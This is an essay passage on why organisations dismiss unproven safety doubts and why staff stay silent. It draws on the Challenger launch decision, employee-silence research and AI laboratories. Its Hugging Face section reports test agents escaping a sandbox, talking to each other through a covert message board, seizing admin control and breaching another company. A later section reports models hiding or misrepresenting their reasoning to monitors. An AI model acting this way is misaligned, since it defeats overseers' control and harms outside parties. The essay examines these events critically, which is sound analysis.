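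Mulloy pointed out weaknesses in this case. Gas had also leaked past rings on a flight at 75°F, some tests at 30°F had produced no leak, and no existing launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. He objected to inventing a rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

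Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the people in Utah muted their line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot, but neither man got a response, and they sat down. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

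Kilminster returned to the line and read out Thiokol's new recommendation. He acknowledged that colder rings would be harder, would take longer to seal and might let more gas through, but said the temperature data were inconclusive. He cited the threefold margin against erosion and the backup ring, and said the boosters would not differ significantly from those flown in January 1985. Two hours earlier Thiokol had used that flight as its main evidence of danger, and it was now using the flight's safe return as the standard for an even colder launch.

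No new measurement had arrived during the half-hour. Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe to launch, the reverse of a normal flight review. Lund described the same change from management's side, saying they had looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

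Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the reversal. He later said he had also refused to sign the recommendation, which Kilminster signed and faxed from Utah. The officials with the final say over the launch never learned that Thiokol had first advised against it. Challenger lifted off at 11.38 the next morning, and a joint in its right booster leaked. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

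McDonald told the commission about the original recommendation, and Boisjoly gave it his memoranda. Both men had been right about the seals, but Thiokol removed McDonald from his post, and Boisjoly said that managers cut him off from NASA and colleagues shunned him. Thiokol reinstated McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint because members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts. Boisjoly went on medical leave in 1986 with post-traumatic stress and never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol without success. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

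### Overruled in one night, or over several years

In the familiar account, managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better, and the commission largely agreed. It found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had reason to hurry because it had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990.

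In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. A waiver, for instance, sounded like an evasion to outsiders but was a formal procedure with its own paperwork. Thiokol's engineers had helped write the justifications for flying with eroded seals and had presented them at successive reviews. Each new piece of damage fell within or close to a range the group had already accepted, and became part of the experience the group used to judge the next.

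On this account, the engineers struggled on 27 January partly because they had earlier certified the joints as an acceptable risk and now had to show in a few hours why a lower temperature changed that. Vaughan also points out that Marshall routinely challenged contractors' data, and that this was the first time Thiokol had recommended against a launch in such a meeting. Most of the managers were engineers too, and Mulloy asked the kind of questions he would have asked about any weak argument.

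Vaughan explains well why a request to wait for 53°F sounded strange to people who had approved so many flights. She is less convincing about the half-hour in Utah when Thiokol's managers made their decision. If a shared technical culture had settled the matter, the two engineers who knew the seals best should have been persuadable, and they were not. Four managers decided without them, after one had told another to stop thinking as an engineer. Years of accepted damage had made the doubt hard to prove, and that night the managers decided that an unproven doubt was no obstacle to launching. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's emphasis on the organisation over the character of particular managers, because it also followed years of treating a problem as routine, in this case strikes by falling foam, and most of the posts at NASA were by then held by different people.

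Escalation of commitment is harder to show here. Grounding the shuttle would have required NASA and Thiokol to go back on several years of their own approvals, which put them in a position similar to that of Staw's students. But the record contains little evidence on whether anyone approved the launch to justify an earlier decision, and normalisation explains most of the behaviour without assuming that motive.

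### What all the flights reveal

Mulloy was right that damage had occurred at both ends of the temperature range. The discussion that night focused on two leaking flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and comparing only those suggests that temperature hardly matters. The commission later plotted all the flights with field-joint damage, and the effect of temperature was still unclear. It became obvious only when the commission added the flights without damage.

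Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analysed the 23 earlier launches from which NASA had recovered the boosters. Sorted by the temperature of the joints, they look like this:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damaged O-rings | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 53, 57, 58, 63 | none |
| 66 to 70°F | 70, 70 | 66, 67, 67, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70 |
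| 72 to 81°F | 75 | 72, 73, 75, 76, 76, 78, 79, 81 |

The middle column alone contains seven temperatures scattered between 53 and 75°F. The two columns together show that all four launches below 65°F damaged the rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones (16 per cent). If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about one in 250. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after the results were known.

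Dalal and his colleagues avoided choosing a line. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of damage changes with each degree. Each booster had three field joints, so a launch exposed six main rings. If p is the probability that any one of them suffers damage at temperature t, their fitted equation is approximately:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

At 75°F the right-hand side is about −3.6, which gives p = 0.03, or 0.2 damaged rings per launch. At 31°F (−1°C), the temperature they used for Challenger, it is about 1.5, which gives p = 0.82, or roughly five damaged rings out of six. They then estimated the chance that damage would cause a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

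These estimates are uncertain, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of Challenger's temperature and the equation may not hold that far down. The engineers also did not have this table. Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a proper chart would have shown the danger and stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misread the engineering, and that on the evening before the launch the engineers did not have the temperatures of all the earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for better data on the seals months before. A demand for numbers that is fair months before a launch may be impossible to meet the night before.

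Even with the full analysis, the decision would have depended on the burden of proof. If "show it is safe" means getting the chance of disaster below 1 per cent, and "show it is unsafe" means getting it above 95 per cent, then the same 13 per cent chance keeps Challenger on the ground under the first rule and lets it fly under the second. The first rule would also have stopped a launch at 60°F and perhaps grounded the whole fleet until Thiokol had redesigned the joint. In hindsight that would have been the right decision, but in many other programmes the same rule would stop useful work over a fault that never does any harm.

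### GPT-4o: a launch date before the test results

The Challenger record consists of sworn testimony and surviving charts. Outsiders know about decisions at OpenAI from the company's own documents, messages that journalists have seen, and mostly anonymous sources. These kinds of evidence deserve different weight.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its leading model, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could keep its launch date. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* summarises the Post's account, in which the company squeezed the testing into one week despite employees' protests. One anonymous source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the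 process."

A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said that rehearsals had left enough time to complete the tests, but agreed that the work had been "squeezed" and said the team had resolved not to do it that way again.

All of this is testimony, and the two anonymous insiders differ mainly about whether a hurried week was enough. Planning a party early proves little, since companies book venues in advance and can cancel them. The published accounts don't settle the more useful question of what OpenAI would have done if one result had been ambiguous on the last day. If it would have launched unless the testers could demonstrate a danger, they were in the same position as Boisjoly. If it would have waited for them to finish, the week was unpleasant but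 the burden of proof had not shifted to them. GPT-4o caused no catastrophe of the kind the tests were looking for, but that doesn't vindicate the schedule, just as 24 safe flights did not vindicate the O-rings.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it that August, giving dates and often times for the main events. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software from an internal store called Artifactory.

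In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, using it as an improvised message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected what looked like someone probing the research network for openings. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

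On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the system. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through another flaw, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

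OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but adds that it is writing with the benefit of hindsight. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hindsight does matter here, because ExploitGym asks a model to behave like a hacker, so an alert about hacking during the test already had an innocent explanation. OpenAI also says that cheating on tests is a long-standing problem across the industry and that it has patched most instances.

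That familiarity resembles the engineers' familiarity with eroded seals, but normalisation of deviance only partly fits the case. Vaughan described a group that repeatedly examined the same kind of damage and formally accepted it each time. At OpenAI, different people saw different signs over about six weeks. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate in early July that the message board existed or what it meant, although responders had identified it on 27 June. If the leaders did not know about the board, they could not have come to regard it as normal. The on-call staff's advice is closer to what Vaughan meant, because they knew about the board and let the test continue. However, this was a single decision rather than a pattern, and OpenAI does not explain the staff's reasoning.

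Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only the events between 7 and 13 July. The account of what staff noticed in May and June is therefore the company's own. Its embarrassing parts are fairly credible, since OpenAI had little reason to invent an alert that it failed to act on.

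A month later the New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives in e-mails, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). The reporters saw messages containing the warnings. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The full article, carried by DT Next, does not make clear whether the reporters saw that answer in writing or heard about it from the employees. The employees, whom the article doesn't name, say that the company added no security measures afterwards, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months but managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

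Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security practices faster. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read the article's framing with some care but not to doubt that the e-mails exist.

OpenAI's technical report implies that the kind of measure the two employees wanted could have made a difference. The company already used other AI systems to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated on models that helped its staff write code, rather than on research and testing. The report estimates that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is the company's own estimate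 of a system it expanded after the breach.

The executives' reported answer is the clearest sign in the OpenAI evidence that the burden of proof had shifted. If the account is accurate, they cited the schedule and did not claim that the monitoring was adequate. The link between the schedule and the breach is less clear, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part. A release date cannot directly explain why staff were testing the research model with so little supervision, unless the same hurry affected the whole testing system.

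The published evidence supports a narrower criticism than the one in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), which concluded that a greedy company had caused the chaos and that someone should replace its management. The employees warned of weak monitoring, which contributed to the failure. No public evidence so far indicates that they predicted agents would break into another company, and it is not known how many other warnings the same executives received that spring.

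Former and current staff have also complained about OpenAI's security against theft. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter who say employees had been warning leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They feared that spies or rivals could easily obtain the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting itself. These accounts make the story about the e-mails more plausible because they describe the same priorities, but they concern outsiders stealing technology rather than AI agents escaping.

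After the breach, OpenAI changed the burden of proof during incidents. If a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the 27 June test, which continued because nobody had established a reason to stop it, would have stopped unless someone could rule out a problem. The rule will interrupt some harmless experiments, and staff who tire of that may start declaring false alarms too readily, a new form of normalisation of deviance. The rule covers only alerts during training, testing and internal use, and does not specify who bears the burden of proof when executives set a release date.

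### Learning from releases

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, objects to a policy behind many of these decisions. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared on 3 October. Days earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers call a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

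Robinson criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He calls it trial and error and argues that it inherently "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the passage.

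There is a good case for releasing modest improvements often. Millions of users find faults that no test would reveal, and a company can learn from small failures before it builds anything capable of a large one. Holding models back until they are perfect would also mean learning about all their faults at once. The argument holds as long as failures stay small enough to learn from. Suppose each round of repairs halves the number of failures, but the next model's greater ability triples the harm each one does. The expected harm then rises by half with every generation, even though the safeguards are improving. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and Robinson's claim that the scale of failures is growing rests mainly on recent incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. That breach occurred during internal testing, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's general habits than about the effects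 of public releases.

Iterative deployment also affects the burden of proof, because a company that treats release as a way of finding faults can answer any unproven doubt by saying that use will show whether it is right. NASA learned about its O-rings in a similar way, by recovering the boosters after each flight and examining the damage. The engineers learned a good deal, but they also came to treat each safe return as permission for the next launch.

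Financial Express reports that Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also calls for new science to keep powerful systems under control when they act alone. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the moment demands a humility that does not come naturally to people who succeeded through extreme confidence. His work gives him more authority on OpenAI's launches than an outside critic has, and unlike the employees who spoke to the Times, he put his name to his criticism. But in the published extracts of his essay, he judges the company's culture without describing a particular doubt that someone set aside. His comparison with aviation also needs qualifying, because NASA in 1986 had layers of formal review and a backup for each seal, and its reviewers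 used those procedures to accept damage to the seals.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back "when we need to slow down". It paused the training of its most advanced models that September. In that statement, OpenAI did not say who must show that a slowdown is needed or how much evidence they must have.

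## Why scientists who have doubts say nothing

When managers will act only on a proven danger, someone with an unproven doubt may see little point in mentioning it. By Friday at the school, four people besides the caretaker have noticed the yellow flames and kept quiet. A teaching assistant on a temporary contract worries that the head won't renew it if she makes a fuss. An older teacher complained about the boiler for three years without result and expects the same response about the heaters. The chemistry teacher knows that a yellow flame can be a bad sign but isn't sure whether it is one in this type of heater. The school secretary assumes that the caretaker has already told the head.

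These four people stay silent for different reasons. One fears the consequences of speaking, one believes it will change nothing, one is unsure of the evidence, and one assumes someone else has raised the matter. A person can have several of these reasons at once, and loyalty to colleagues or to the mission may add to any of them.

A rough formula separates them. Suppose a person speaks when p × e × n × B is greater than C. As before, p is the chance that the doubt is right. e is the chance that speaking would change the decision, and n is the chance that nobody else has raised the doubt. B is how much the person values preventing the harm, and C is how much they expect to lose by speaking. With p at 0.2, e at 0.3, n at 0.5 and B at 100, the left side is 3. Protecting the teaching assistant's job might bring her C below 3. The same protection wouldn't get the older teacher to speak, because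 he puts e at zero and would stay silent even if he had almost nothing to lose.

If fear keeps people silent, we would expect them to speak when they have least to lose: when they can do so anonymously, when another employer would readily hire them, or after they have resigned. If they believe that speaking will change nothing, we would expect them to stay silent even on an anonymous form. People often come to believe this after raising concerns without result, so long-serving staff may be quieter than newcomers. They may start speaking again after seeing someone else's warning change a decision.

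Scientists who are unsure wait for better evidence and speak once a test has failed, which may be after the release. Those who know the subject best may hesitate longest because they can see the gaps in their own case. If people rely on one another to report faults, each of fifty people who see the same fault is less likely to report it than someone who is the only one to see it.

### What employees keep to themselves

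Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time business degree classes, who worked in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise, and only around half usually felt comfortable raising concerns. They most often stayed silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 per cent mentioned.

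The employees most often said they kept quiet because they feared others would see them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. One employee said, "Even if I did comment on the issue, it was unlikely to change anything."

The 85 per cent figure includes anyone who had kept quiet about even one important matter, so it does not show what share of their concerns employees withhold. The sample was also small and made up of people studying to advance their careers, who may worry more than most about how their superiors see them. The interviews are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how common silence is.

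People may also stay silent because of beliefs they have never consciously examined. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed about 190 employees at a large technology company and then ran three further studies. They identified five such beliefs: that criticising a project will offend a boss who feels attached to it, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, that one should not go over the boss's head, that one should not embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up harms careers. These beliefs helped to explain silence even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. Employees form them partly through early experience with authority, so they may stay silent even in a workplace where nobody would punish them for speaking up.

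The rule about solid data especially discourages people from raising safety doubts, which are unproven by definition. An engineer who follows it will report a broken part but not a worrying pattern. The rules about the boss also encourage people to speak privately rather than ask a question in a meeting, even when others at the meeting would recognise the problem.

People can be reluctant to give bad news even when doing so poses no risk to their careers. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students learn that another participant should phone home for either good or bad news. The students passed on the good news more fully than the bad, even though they had not caused the bad news and the recipient had no power over them. Bond and Anderson (1987) found that people hesitated before giving someone a poor test result if the recipient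 could see them, but not if they were out of sight, so part of the reluctance seems to come from concern about how they appear to the recipient. Passing on family news to a stranger is very different from giving an executive a technical warning, but these experiments suggest that an engineer may delay or shorten a warning even without fearing punishment.

Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later linked silence to a feeling of powerlessness in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes the three studies, and IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the link was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. Feeling powerless can make speaking up seem both riskier and less likely to change anything, so these results don't show which of the two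 keeps people quiet.

The best-known evidence that people rely on others to act comes from a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and each heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. A meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) found that the presence of others matters less when the danger is clear, as it rarely is with a safety doubt.

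*The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala, 2019) reports a survey in a large company and experiments in which people were less likely to raise a problem with a manager when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. A whole team can therefore know about a fault for months without telling anyone who could fix it.

Using a meta-analysis and new data of their own, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that how often employees speak up is a poor guide to how often they hold back. An engineer may report ten small faults in a week and withhold the one that would delay the launch. Believing that one has influence was associated mainly with speaking up more, and feeling safe mainly with withholding less. If those links are causal, a company that only protects people who speak up will reduce silence somewhat but may not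 hear many more doubts.

### What people do and what they think they would do

In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange made an unethical request of 149 students at VU University Amsterdam, one at a time, and gave each an easy way to report it.

A stern experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students, then told them a made-up story. He said he was studying sensory deprivation, in which people spend time unable to see or hear anything. In an earlier run in Rome, he said, all six participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had begged to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and that a university committee was considering whether to allow it.

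The experimenter asked the student to write a message urging the people the student had named to take part. He left the room for three minutes so that the student could think. Then he led the student to a second room with a computer, a stack of forms from the research committee and a mailbox. The message had to be enthusiastic, with at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the bad effects. A student who thought the study unethical could put an unsigned form in the mailbox. The experimenter then left again for seven minutes.

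The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what a typical student at their university would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they predicted for a typical student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

About three-quarters of the students wrote the message and reported nothing, although fewer than one in 25 of those asked to predict their own behavior expected to do so. Fourteen students reported the study. Nine of them had also written the message, and the other five had refused. Students who obeyed scored much like the rest on standard personality tests.

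The experiment almost entirely removed two of the four reasons for staying silent. The form was anonymous, and the students had no job to lose. They also didn't have to interpret ambiguous data, because the experimenter had told them about the harm. Some may have thought the committee already knew enough, and others may have found it awkward to defy the man who had just given them instructions.

These percentages do not apply to expert staff. A safety researcher has professional duties, knows the subject and can spend days thinking and talking to colleagues, which should make speaking easier. But a researcher's evidence is usually less clear, and the personal stakes are far higher. The gap between prediction and behaviour probably does apply. An employee who says in a survey that she would report a dangerous model may be sincere and still not do it. An executive who says "my people would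 tell me" is making the same kind of prediction about others that the Dutch students got wrong.

### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, one of the two researchers who identified the unspoken rules, is better known for her work on psychological safety. This is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without the others humiliating or punishing them. A team can have a high level of psychological safety and still build a dangerous machine.

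Edmondson measures psychological safety with seven statements, which team members rate from very inaccurate to very accurate. One is that members can bring up problems and tough issues. Another is that the team often holds mistakes against people, and she reverses the scores for negative statements like this. She checks whether members of the same team give similar answers before averaging them into a team score. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she applied the scale to 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with higher scores sought feedback and discussed their errors more.

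Many later studies have found similar correlations between feeling safe and speaking up, but these do not prove that feeling safe makes people speak. The reverse is also plausible, since people who have raised problems and received a fair hearing have good reason to feel safe. A capable manager could also make people both feel safe and speak up. When the same people rate how safe their team feels and how open they are themselves, a cheerful mood can raise both scores. The findings also may not apply to release decisions, because discussing an error in an order for office chairs differs from telling an executive to miss a release date.

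In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson found, contrary to her expectation, that the better teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to admit errors, while the other units hid theirs. The number of concerns employees file at an AI company is just as hard to interpret, because a low number could mean there is little to report or that nobody dares to report it.

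### Doubts inside AI laboratories

Much of the evidence about AI models is probabilistic, so an honest doubt can look like a mistake. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action once in every 1,000 tasks. A researcher who runs 500 tests has a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. If she sees it and a colleague repeats the tests, the colleague has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding nothing. The first researcher may then decide her result was a fluke. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will take that action about 1,000 times a day.

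A researcher with doubts can't easily ask an outsider for a second opinion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources said that the most advanced of these sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Outside experts cannot test a model they cannot use, and a researcher who sends them the records may breach a duty of confidentiality. Non-disparagement agreements are a separate constraint, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes insiders protesting about them in 2024. The researcher has to look for confirmation among colleagues who work for the same company and to the same schedule.

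Employees need less certainty to report a doubt under the companies' formal rules than under the unspoken ones. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four AI companies answered yes when asked whether their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. An employee who has read such a policy may still feel foolish going to a senior scientist with one odd result in 500.

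Pay in company shares makes losing a job more expensive. The shares usually vest over several years, and employees who leave forfeit those that have not yet vested. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that raising a doubt will cost her the job. Her expected loss is $150,000 before she counts her salary. She also has a financial reason to favour the launch, because a delay could reduce the value of her shares. But once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, employees can sell their vested shares, and some will become rich enough to stop worrying about their next job. Fear should therefore be strongest among recent recruits, whose shares are mostly unvested.

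Early interviews suggest that some people stay silent for a less selfish reason, to keep their influence over later decisions. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a company that had written a report for the US State Department, said it had spoken to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose that influence if they went public. This is a respectable reason to wait for a more important occasion, but it applies equally to every release, so a person can keep waiting and never speak up. The interviews predate the current models and most of the current safety policies, and Gladstone did not identify which lab each complaint came from.

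More recent interviews suggest that people expect subtle penalties for raising concerns. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, spoke to current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one insider expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Others suspected that reporting would be ineffective or even a trap. AIWI was collecting this evidence for a campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies, and people who distrust their employer may have been more eager to talk to it. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many.

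*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports the newest survey, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40 per cent mentioned losing shares. These figures are hard to interpret, and Movchan Agency, which ran the survey, published it on its own blog.

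The question combined very different concerns, so a worker who let an exaggerated sales claim pass counts in the 82 per cent alongside one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. It also covered only people who stayed quiet because speaking up felt risky, so it doesn't show how many did so because they were unsure or thought a colleague had already spoken. And "AI workers" is a much larger group than the researchers at the few companies building the most capable models. The survey is reasonable evidence that fear for one's career is common in the industry, but not that four in five laboratory scientists are hiding safety doubts.

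AIWI has designed a more suitable survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and questions that only an insider could answer help to exclude impostors. The survey will still depend on volunteers, so it may attract people with a grievance and miss those who are too frightened to take part.

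Many AI staff speak about danger in general terms. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Amodei among the signatories, and an employee risks little by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said in a published interview that he puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Palisade Research, which recorded the interview, acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Even so, these statements show that someone can express serious fears about AI and keep a job at a laboratory. Telling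 a manager to hold back a particular model because of a particular result is harder, since it requires evidence and threatens a colleague's deadline.

Doubts can also circulate widely among people who cannot act on them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, an employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger) quotes another who said that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Messaging colleagues does not count as speaking up if none of them can delay a release, and when everyone in a chat agrees, each member may feel that the matter has already been raised. After Coxon spoke, some employees began urging top executives to pause, according to six people cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). They may have felt safer because others were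 speaking up too, or thought that executives were finally ready to listen, but the reporting does not distinguish between these explanations.

It is debatable whether speaking up is futile. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff, journalists and campaigners has achieved a remarkable amount for little effort. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, he says, and the companies fear losing talented employees who decide they are working for the villains. If he is right, many researchers underestimate their influence. But he may overstate the effect, because he is encouraging people to object and successful objections are easier to notice than ignored ones. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring say that nothing came of it. Both accounts could be accurate if companies respond to pressure from many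 employees at once but not to an e-mail from one or two.

### When silence is reasonable

Some doubts are not worth raising. If 1,000 employees each sent one weak concern a week and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, more than six full-time reviewers could handle. Reviewers would start to skim and could miss a serious warning. A researcher who can settle her doubt with ten minutes of reading should do that first. If she has already raised it and received a reasoned answer, she has little to gain by raising it again unless she has learned something new.

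However, scientists need far less evidence to mention a doubt than to justify a hold. In the earlier example, a three-day hold that could avert a harm of 5,000 was justified only if the chance of danger was above 1.8 per cent. If the time spent reading a short message counts as a harm of 1 on the same scale, the message is worth sending when the chance is above 0.02 per cent, provided that the reader would act on a true warning. People who wait until they could defend a delay are using the wrong threshold. Their hunch may also be the second or third that points to the same fault.

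Staying quiet because others already know is sensible only if the right people know. Some responders at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board before the leaders of incident response did. Anyone who assumed the leaders knew would have been wrong, and could have found out by asking. The school secretary has more reason to think the right people know, because the caretaker reported the yellow flames on Monday. But she has seen soot on the wall above the heater in her office, and he hasn't been in there all week, so he may not know about it.

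## Loyalty to colleagues and to the mission, and when it gives way

Loyalty to a colleague, to the school and to its mission also gives the school secretary reasons to keep quiet about the soot on her office wall. The deputy head stayed up all night installing the heaters, and the governors may blame him if she reports it. The school has been struggling to fill its places, and a rumour about dangerous classrooms would put parents off. She believes in the school's work, and closing a week before exams would hurt pupils who have prepared for two years.

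The secretary's loyalties could equally give her reasons to speak. The deputy head spends all day in a room with one of the heaters. A poisoned child would harm the school far more than a rumour, and pupils with carbon monoxide poisoning can't sit exams. So knowing that she is loyal doesn't tell us what she will do. But speaking up would cause trouble today, whereas the heaters may never hurt anyone, so it is easier to see how loyalty favours silence.

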